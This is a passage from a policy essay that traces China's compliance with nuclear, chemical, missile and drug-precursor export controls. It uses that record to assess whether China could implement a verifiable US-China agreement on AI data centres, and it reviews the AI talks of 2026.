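China's leaders objected that non-proliferation let strong countries keep their weapons while weak ones gave theirs up. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT "a big nuclear collusion" between the two superpowers and "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states", according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002). The treaty does treat its members unequally, since the five nuclear powers may keep their arsenals and need only negotiate in good faith about giving them up.

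Chinese officials also believed that the superpowers' nuclear weapons drove other countries to seek their own, and concluded that the superpowers had to disarm first. American leaders had threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and China had built its own bomb in response. Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, argued in 1985 that nobody could sensibly discuss new nuclear states without also discussing the growth of existing arsenals. China made the same complaint about trade in technology when it called the supplier groups a rich countries' cartel.

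In practice China was more cautious than this rhetoric suggested. In 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, Foreign Minister Chen Yi said it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. Pakistan was the main exception. According to American intelligence, China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, which helped an ally balance India.

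Beijing now describes its role very differently. Its November 2025 arms control white paper presents China as a proponent of "global security governance", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Medeiros gives most of the credit to American diplomacy, drawing on more than 70 interviews with Chinese and American officials and experts. The United States offered trade, technology and summits, and threatened sanctions. In some cases, he argues, China would probably not have acted without this diplomacy, and in others the United States only made it move faster or further. Pressure worked best when Chinese officials already accepted the principle at stake, when the state could control its exporters, and when Beijing wanted better relations with Washington more than it wanted the sale. Medeiros keeps the same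 main argument in his later book, *Reluctant Restraint*.

If he is right, we would expect China to act after a specific demand, often close to a deadline, and to get something in return. We would also expect it to be tempted to retreat when relations with Washington worsen.

Johnston's *Social States* looks instead at Chinese diplomats in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked forum in Geneva where governments negotiate arms treaties. It examines three ways a group can change its members: they copy its routines, seek its approval or are persuaded by its arguments. It concludes that growing contact with these bodies made Chinese officials more willing to accept treaties that restrained China. Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of organisations, including the International Monetary Fund and the UN Environment Programme.

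This kind of learning should be slow. It should start among the diplomats and specialists who attend the meetings, go furthest where China is a member of the relevant organisation, and continue despite disputes with the United States.

If China acts out of self-interest, it will act early when a rule requires it to give up little or protects it from a danger, and hold out against controls on exports that earn money or arm an ally. At first, commercial interest worked against controls. Hu found that China's nuclear industry had more than 300,000 workers and that its military orders fell in the 1980s. In 1989 only 42% of its output was civilian, the lowest share of any defence industry, so it badly needed foreign customers. By 2005, however, China wanted foreign companies to bring in advanced technology, and the Arms Control Association argued that it needed better export controls to attract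 them.

These explanations overlap. In Medeiros's account, whether pressure worked depended on China's foreign policy interests and whether it accepted the principle involved, so evidence of learning does not refute him. It is useful to ask which cause best explains why China adopted a particular rule when it did.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, of carrying two chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. China denied it. The ship waited at sea for weeks until the two governments agreed on a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi inspectors, with American technical advisers, found neither chemical. China demanded an apology, and the United States refused.

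The episode shows that American pressure could force China to accept a search, but it is much weaker evidence that pressure produced China's chemical regulations. China had signed the CWC that January, six months before the accusation, and it issued the regulations more than two years after the search. The affair may have taught officials that good licensing records make such accusations easier to answer, but the timing does not show that it did.

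The search also made later American accusations easier to dismiss. In February 1996, China's foreign ministry denied American reports that a Chinese company had sold nuclear equipment to Pakistan. It said that past allegations had "proved false", although the main allegation this time was true.

### Ring magnets and the pledge of May 1996

The equipment was 5,000 custom-made ring magnets for the bearings of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A subsidiary of CNNC, China's state nuclear company, had sold them to Pakistan's Kahuta laboratory, the main source of highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons. While the Chinese foreign ministry was denying the sale, CNNC officials admitted it but said the magnets were not good enough for centrifuges.

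A 1994 American law required sanctions if the Chinese government had "wilfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's work. The harshest penalty would have cancelled $10 billion in US government loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. For about three months Washington approved no new loans of this kind, to show Beijing it was serious. But the penalty would have hurt American exporters too, so both governments had reason to settle.

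China and the United States discussed the magnet sale during a crisis over Taiwan. In March 1996 China was testing missiles off the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. US Secretary of State Warren Christopher and China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, discussed the sale in The Hague in April. On 11 May China announced that it did not assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. The United States imposed no sanctions, saying it had no evidence that China's leaders had knowingly approved the sale.

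The published pledge did not mention magnets or define "assistance". American officials said China had privately confirmed that the pledge covered future sales of ring magnets. One senior official admitted he could not promise that the two governments defined assistance the same way.

Medeiros's account of this case strongly supports the pressure explanation, because China made a specific concession under a specific threat. But it also suggests that Beijing had its own reason to want better rules. Foreign ministry officials privately said that they had not known about the sale. If so, a state company had brought China close to heavy sanctions without consulting the diplomats who had to deal with the consequences. A licensing system would give the ministry a say before the next such sale. Medeiros reports that the government spent the following year and a half preparing new regulations.

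### The nuclear bargain of 1997

The United States and China had agreed in 1985 to cooperate on civilian nuclear power, but American companies could not export reactors under the agreement until the president certified to Congress that China met non-proliferation standards, and no president had done so. Around 1994 the United States suggested that it could put the agreement into effect if China took certain steps, and serious negotiations began in spring 1995, according to Wolf.

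By the time of the main talks, from June 1996 to October 1997, Washington had four conditions:

- China must end help to Pakistan's unsafeguarded facilities and its nuclear explosives programme.
- It must join a multilateral export control group.
- It must set up effective controls on nuclear and dual-use exports.
- It must curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran, even under safeguards.

China did most of this by the deadline. It issued its nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee in October. President Jiang Zemin met President Bill Clinton in Washington on 29 October. The dual-use regulations followed in June 1998, as China had promised.

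China found the Iranian condition the hardest to accept, because the NPT allowed the sales and China considered them legitimate. During the summit, Qian gave his American counterpart a written assurance that China would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and would end its existing cooperation after finishing two small projects.

Medeiros argues that Jiang mainly wanted a successful summit. Jiang's trip was the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since 1985, and Beijing saw it as a chance to repair relations after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and the Taiwan crisis. The hope of buying American reactors explains little of his concessions. China was cutting back its plans for nuclear power and already had reactors on order from France, Canada and Russia. As of 2002 it had bought none from the United States. Some Chinese military and defence industry officials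 thought Jiang had given too much away.

The pressure explanation fits 1997 very well, since Washington set its conditions in advance and China met them in time for the summit. But the ring magnets affair had already led China to start work on better export rules, so American pressure probably brought the rules forward and made them stricter rather than creating them. By contrast, Medeiros thinks China would probably not have made its promise on Iran without the United States, and no treaty or Chinese plan was leading toward it.

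### Five decisions compared

China's decision to join the NPT is the hardest to explain by pressure. Officials had debated it privately since about 1987. Medeiros found that they were encouraged by American and Soviet progress on arms control, by the growing number of developing countries in the treaty, and by worries about nuclear weapons spreading in Asia. China sent observers to the treaty's review conference in August 1990. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty.

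China announced its own decision that August, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. He was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come since Tiananmen, and Japan supplied about 70% of China's development aid. Kaifu had come partly to press China on arms sales and nuclear proliferation, so outside pressure had some influence on the timing, though Japan's mattered more than America's.

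Medeiros himself lists joining the NPT as a decision that American policy did not influence. That may go slightly too far, since he also reports that membership was a condition for putting the 1985 nuclear agreement into effect, and that this condition won support within China's nuclear industry for joining.

The table compares this decision with the four sets of rules.

| Decision | Specific outside demand | Signs of learning | China's own interests | Best explanation |
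|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT (announced 1991, joined 1992) | A condition for American nuclear trade, but not the main cause; Japan also pressed | Several years of debate; observers sent in 1990 | Ending isolation; fear of nuclear neighbours | Self-interest and learning |
| Chemical regulations (December 1995) | No American demand known; the CWC required such rules | China took part in the negotiations from the early 1980s | Past victim of chemical weapons; large chemical trade | Self-interest and learning |
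| Nuclear export regulations (September 1997) | Yes, with a summit as the deadline | Officials had learned from the ring magnets affair | Control over state exporters | Pressure |
| Missile export regulations (August 2002) | Yes; China had promised them in November 2000 | Little; China was outside the MTCR | Satellite launches; hopes of joining the MTCR | Pressure |
| Biological export regulations (October 2002) | None known, but a summit was days away | Little for 18 years after joining the BWC | Completing its set of export rules | Unclear; timing favours pressure |

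China acted on chemicals before the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bound it and without any known American demand. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that China had "lambasted" the NPT, the CWC and the test ban treaty for years before signing them. That description fits the NPT much better than the CWC. Medeiros's thesis traces China's support for banning chemical weapons to the 1970s, and to Japan's use of them against Chinese troops. The CWC also gave China, a large exporter, a commercial reason to join, because it restricts members' chemical trade with countries outside the treaty.

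Diplomats negotiated the CWC in the Conference on Disarmament, one of the bodies Johnston studied, so learning may have mattered too. But American pressure affected the details of China's chemical controls. In 1998 China added ten chemicals that the CWC does not cover, and Medeiros counts this among the steps China would probably not have taken without the United States.

China's motive for issuing the biological regulations, 11 days before Jiang's summit with President George W. Bush, is harder to determine. Arms Control Today reported that American officials had pressed for the missile rules in numerous talks, but for the biological rules it noted only that the dates coincided. China also revised its arms export rules that October, so it could have issued the biological regulations as a gesture before the summit, as part of a planned set of laws, or both.

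The timing of a Chinese rule is, by itself, weak evidence of American pressure. The United States raised non-proliferation at nearly every presidential meeting with China, so almost any new Chinese rule would have come soon before or after an American request. Conditions set in advance, as in 1997, or a promise made in return for sanctions relief, as in 2000, are much better evidence.

The comparison also helps explain why missile controls caused more trouble than nuclear ones. China had belonged to the IAEA since 1984, and its nuclear officials attended the agency's conference every year. It was not a member of the MTCR, which it regarded as a club that wrote rules for others. Johnston's argument therefore predicts that China would accept missile controls less readily. But Chinese companies also had strong financial reasons to sell missile technology, and Beijing wanted to arm Pakistan,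 so self-interest would lead to the same result.

### Drug precursors for North America

China's recent controls on drug ingredients, known as precursors, were part of a bargain much like those of the 1990s, although they concern crime and public health instead of weapons. Traffickers turn precursors into drugs such as fentanyl, which has killed a great many Americans. In November 2025, less than two weeks after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China began requiring permits to export certain precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada. The United States had agreed to halve a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl.

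On 22 September 2026 China lengthened the list for the three countries from 16 chemicals to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). Exporters also need permits to send 41 listed chemicals to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. They do not need these permits for any other destination.

A rule aimed at three North American countries is not necessarily a favour to Washington, because China also targets its precursor permits by destination where American pressure is a less likely reason. Requiring permits for every destination would do more to keep precursors from traffickers, who could no longer avoid the rule by routing shipments through a fourth country. Yet China also has a separate list for Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. All three border China, and drugs made there can end up on Chinese streets. The list for these neighbours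 is longer than the North American one, which suggests that China controls more when its own people are at risk.

The timing of the extension matters more than its size, because it shows that a trade dispute did not end this concession. In August 2026 China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States as part of a package of countermeasures. Seven weeks later it expanded the precursor controls instead of suspending them. But the precursor controls were less than a year old, and China may still have expected something in return.

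### Do bargained concessions last?

China has sometimes withdrawn cooperation when relations with the United States worsened. In 1992 it dropped the sale of a small research reactor to Iran, which Medeiros links to a close vote in Congress on China's trade terms. But the same year, according to Hu, it answered the American sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan by announcing that it would sell Iran a much larger power reactor. That November it left talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on arms sales to the Middle East.

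Medeiros found that many Chinese officials regarded promises made to Washington, especially those about missiles, as political pledges that depended on good relations. He argues that American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some of its bilateral pledges and lose interest in new arms control treaties. The Arms Control Association described a similar "bargain-embedded approach" in 2005. It reported that NORINCO, the sanctioned state arms company, had offered to set up an internal compliance programme if the United States lifted its sanctions, but Washington refused.

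The nuclear promise on Iran was more durable. In May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called an accident, and China suspended arms control talks with the United States for about a year. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off China's coast. Yet from 1997 to 2001 the CIA consistently reported that China was keeping its promise on Iran, and in 2004 Wolf still listed the end of most nuclear cooperation with Iran among China's achievements.

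China also kept the promise in an early test of enforcement. In January 1998 American intelligence found that a Chinese nuclear company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tonnes of a chemical used to process uranium. Washington told Beijing, which investigated and stopped the deal.

Drug control shows more clearly that China tends to suspend cooperation while keeping its domestic law in place. In August 2022 it broke off anti-drug cooperation with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in late 2023. But China left in force its 2019 ban on fentanyl-type drugs as a class, which had also followed a bargain between presidents.

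In these cases China suspended talks and took back promises about particular sales, but it kept its published rules, possibly because exporters and officials come to depend on a rule once the government has an office and a procedure to apply it. Repealing a rule is also more public than cancelling a meeting. But China may have written into law the concessions it already expected to keep, in which case making them law was not why they lasted. Officials could also quietly relax licensing without repealing any rules, as with the missile rules.

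## The argument from these precedents to an AI agreement

Anyone who wants to use China's weapons treaties to predict how it would handle an AI agreement needs an argument with roughly these steps:

1. China has carried out international duties that were precisely listed and internationally checked.
2. Governments could write duties on AI in the same form.
3. The conditions that led China to comply with the earlier duties would also hold for AI.
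4. So China could carry out an AI agreement.

The word "could" in the conclusion covers both ability and willingness. Premises 1 and 2 are about whether Chinese ministries would be able to run such a system, and only premise 3 is about whether Beijing would want to.

### Premise 1: the record on listed and checked duties

The chemical industry provides the best support for this argument. China had its rules in place before the CWC bound it, files its declarations on time and has had hundreds of inspections at civilian plants. Its record is worse where a duty was vague or nobody could check it. Sales of missile parts continued after China's pledge of November 2000, and American questions about biological research remain unanswered. This contrast suggests that lists and inspections themselves improve compliance.

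The main objection is that the chemical industry is the only full example. IAEA inspectors also visit Chinese nuclear plants, but China chooses which plants to offer. Even under the CWC, inspectors have seen only sites that China declared, because no member has ever asked for a challenge inspection.

China also chose which duties to accept. It ratified the CWC when it had little to give up, and it has not ratified the test ban treaty. A government that accepts only easy duties will build up a good record, but that record is poor evidence of how it would carry out a hard one. It is safer to rely on the narrower premise that China has run a large system of declarations and visits for civilian industry, which is enough to show that it has the ability to carry out such duties.

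### Premise 2: whether AI duties can be listed and checked

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Governments can count chips and buildings, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They conclude that the methods could eventually serve as backups for one another, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

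Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and verify how their owners use them. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

Neither design depends on China having kept its past promises. Its record matters mainly as evidence that Beijing can administer such a system. Commentators on this year's US-China talks make little use of the record either. In *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), Fred Teng, who heads an American institute on relations with China, draws a parallel with Cold War cooperation between Washington and Moscow to reduce nuclear risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer,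 2026) cites newer evidence that China takes the subject seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's.

The objection to premise 2 is that the danger comes from models, which are much harder to list than chips. Singer points out that tests for dangerous abilities are new, mostly unstandardised and technically complex, and that a model can change after release as developers update it and users discover what it can do. A duty to keep dangerous models from the public would therefore resemble the biological weapons ban, which depends on purpose and has no list. For now, a duty based on the CWC would have to apply to hardware.

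### A duty to declare large data centres

Suppose an agreement required each member to declare every data centre with more than 5,000 advanced AI chips and to admit international inspectors to those with more than 20,000. The numbers are invented, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a lower threshold for declaring a plant than for inspecting it.

| Stage | What China did for the CWC | What it might do for data centres |
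|---|---|---|
| Approval | Standing Committee decided to ratify (1996) | Review by the Party's Central Committee, then a Standing Committee decision |
| Regulation | State Council regulations (1995) | State Council regulations requiring operators to register and report |
| Threshold list | Four categories of chemicals | Chip models, with a formula for comparing them |
| Ministry office | Now in MIIT | Probably MIIT, which also regulates telecommunications |
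| Provincial staff | Industry departments | The same departments, using electricity records |
| Online declaration | Yearly, through MIIT's data system | Quarterly: chips, power use, owner and main users |
| Visit | 24 to 96 hours at the plant | A few days in the machine halls |

If a company in Inner Mongolia planned a data centre with 24,000 chips, its approval file would go to the province and then to MIIT, much as a chemical plant's would. Provincial officials should find the centre more easily than small chemical workshops, because it would draw tens of megawatts from the grid. China would probably have far fewer data centres than chemical sites subject to inspection, so inspectors could visit each one often.

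Annual reports would be too slow. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the company uses 40% of that capacity, the centre can perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. That is about seven times the training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The company could train such a model and return to ordinary work well before its next annual report was due.

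The inspectors could check the company's figures against other records, as the OPCW does when it compares importers' and exporters' reports. The United States would have records of the chips it had licensed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. American records would then cover up to about 750,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. No foreign seller has records of Chinese-made chips, which accounted for more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025.

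During the visit, inspectors could count the racks, compare serial numbers with purchase records and check the electricity bill against the declared equipment. If they found 24,000 chips, the declaration would be right, but they would still not know what the chips had been computing, because a machine hall looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model to attack computer networks. To find out, they would need the company's logs or monitoring devices of the kind Baker and colleagues describe.

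The new regulations would also have to specify who the inspectors are. If they were American officials instead of an international body's staff, the 2024 rule on foreign visits might bar the company from admitting them without the commerce ministry's consent.

China's record on chemical arms control is good evidence that an AI agreement could work up to the declaration stage, since the offices, forms and habits already exist. It is much weaker evidence that inspection visits could work, because they would have to reveal more than chemical inspections do.

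### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Chemicals have to be physically moved, and inspectors can weigh them. A trained model is a set of files, so a company could easily copy it to another site and delete the original before inspectors arrived. A duty to declare data centres could therefore limit who trains large models, but not who holds them afterwards.

Chinese developers also release nearly all their models as open source, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Anyone can download such a model and modify it without the developer's knowledge. The CWC's export rules have no provision for a product that its maker gives away worldwide.

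Computing also moves more easily than chemical production. The company could keep each building below the threshold by splitting its chips among six connected buildings, with 4,000 in each. A good rule would count linked buildings together, though inspectors would then have to trace the links. The company could also rent chips abroad. In mid-November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, but a declaration that covered only buildings in China would leave out any chips that Chinese companies still rent abroad.

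Thresholds go out of date quickly. If better chips and methods every year halved the number of chips a model needs, a model that takes 20,000 chips today would take 2,500 in three years, below even the threshold for declaration. CWC members took 22 years to amend their list of chemicals for the first time. Chinese officials can revise a domestic list quickly, so agreement between the United States and China on each new number would take longer.

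Data centres also hold more secrets than chemical plants. Chemical inspectors can protect a company's recipes by limiting what their instruments identify. A large data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and government work on the same machines. Inspectors with enough access to learn what the chips were doing might also be able to read this material.

If an AI agreement exempted military data centres, as China's safeguards agreement exempts military nuclear sites, either country could move forbidden work into them. If it covered them, China and the United States would both have to open some of their most sensitive buildings to inspectors.

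Some of these problems may have technical solutions, such as a device that reports how much training took place without revealing the model. But the country that hosts the device has to trust it. According to Fudan University, American rules that send chips bound for China through the United States for testing have raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. A security feature that an American company built into a chip to verify an agreement would raise the same fears. American officials would have equal reason to doubt a device made in China.

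### Premise 3: whether the same conditions would hold

China accepted the CWC under favourable conditions. It had been a victim of chemical weapons, its diplomats had helped write the treaty, the ban applied equally to every member, and staying out would have hurt its chemical trade.

Some of these conditions could recur in an AI agreement. China would presumably help write it, and the same thresholds could apply to both countries. Both governments also fear criminals and terrorists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks were meant to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in September that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua.

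The strongest reason to doubt the premise is that more is at stake with AI. By 1997 chemical weapons had little military value for China, which had nuclear weapons and had already dismantled what it called a small chemical programme. AI is a strategic priority for both the Chinese and US governments. According to Fudan University, Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that each country wants the best models to prevail over the other, but also fears the security threats that those models create.

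The more a government could gain from cheating, the better inspections have to be. Suppose it gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds *G* / (*G* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and about 91% if the gain is ten times the loss. Inspections good enough to deter a chemical company or ministry with little to gain might not deter a government that expected a secret AI programme to give it a decisive advantage.

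Countries sometimes accept inspections even when the stakes are high. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear missile sites in 1987, when each regarded the other as its main enemy. But China has no such agreement. It rejects three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia as "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible", according to Guancha, a Chinese news site. It wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first.

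Nuclear weapons may therefore be a better guide than chemical ones to how China would treat limits on AI. China stopped nuclear test explosions in 1996, which restrained a weapon it cared about, but it has not accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. It could object for the same reason to a cap on AI that preserved an American lead. But a cap that stopped both countries at the same level would give the country that was behind time to catch up. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", so Beijing might find an equal cap more attractive than Washington would.

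### What the United States could offer

If American pressure and rewards explain many of China's earlier rules, the United States would probably have to offer something for an AI agreement too. In the 1990s it could offer satellite launches, reactor sales and summits. The obvious equivalent now is access to advanced chips.

Singer thinks the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and so does Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls. Their views are understandable, since the chips would strengthen the programme that the agreement was meant to restrain.

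Fudan University, by contrast, calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. It also thinks China is unlikely to accept conditional American approvals as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on a foreign supply it considers insecure.

Chips may be losing their value as an inducement. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence. If the United States will not offer better chips and China does not want these, the method of offering inducements, which produced China's nuclear and missile export rules, is largely unavailable. An AI agreement would then depend more on China seeing an advantage in it, as it did with the chemical rules.

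### The US-China talks in 2026

China and the United States have so far agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans in charge of military decisions. None of these agreements requires either country to declare a data centre or admit an inspector.

The first official meeting on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted export controls lifted. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second Trump administration then let the dialogue lapse.

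Talks on AI revived after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to CSIS, China announced a new dialogue on AI without giving a date, and the United States at first issued no matching statement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. This fits poorly with the advice to separate AI safety from chips, because the same negotiators were also bargaining over tariffs.

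During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match almost word for word except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

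The accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less well. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, Sputnik reported. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records neither agreement, but says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control.

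*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. China's missile pledges of the 1990s were similarly unclear at the start, and the two governments argued for years about what China had promised. The military AI understanding would also be very hard for an outsider to check, because a human could approve an AI system's targets in seconds without examining them.

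### Should the talks aim at arms control?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that they should not. They think the dialogue should be a regular exchange between technical experts on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would act in exchange for action by the other, and the two should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Red lines might come later, once the exchanges had restored some trust.

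Others want more. McGuire has called for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation.

China's record partly supports both sides of this debate. It adopted its chemical regulations without any known American demand, which fits Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" steps that each country takes for its own reasons. But outsiders can judge how well China carried out those regulations only because the treaty added declarations and inspections. If China adopted strict testing rules for AI on its own, the United States would have no comparable way to find out whether officials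 enforced them. A modest dialogue might reduce some risks, but it would produce little evidence about whether China would carry out a binding agreement.

The choice of officials also matters. China's chemical system works through an office whose staff know the factories. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the AI talks. He could make commitments that a technical official could not, but Triolo argues that this would help only if both delegations also included people who understood the models.

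### Visits to nuclear sites

American and Chinese officials have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites a CNN report of 6 October. China raised the idea first, in meetings with American officials in 2026. The discussions covered US national laboratories, equivalent Chinese facilities and nuclear test sites.

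If these visits take place, they would be a closer precedent for AI than chemical inspections, because nuclear weapons laboratories, like leading AI laboratories, do secret research of great strategic value. A Chinese proposal to open such laboratories, even briefly, would be evidence against the view that Beijing will admit foreigners only to buildings it cares little about.

Guancha describes the talks as preliminary and informal, held mostly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and closer to building trust than to inspection. China had not commented publicly at the time. In March it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries around a nuclear facility in Chongqing that had already closed. China still refuses talks that could limit its nuclear build-up, and Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to Sputnik.

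The host of a visit of this kind chooses what to show, and the visitors have no right to ask to see anything else. An agreement on data centres would need inspectors with the right to check declarations, including at sites the host would prefer to keep closed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
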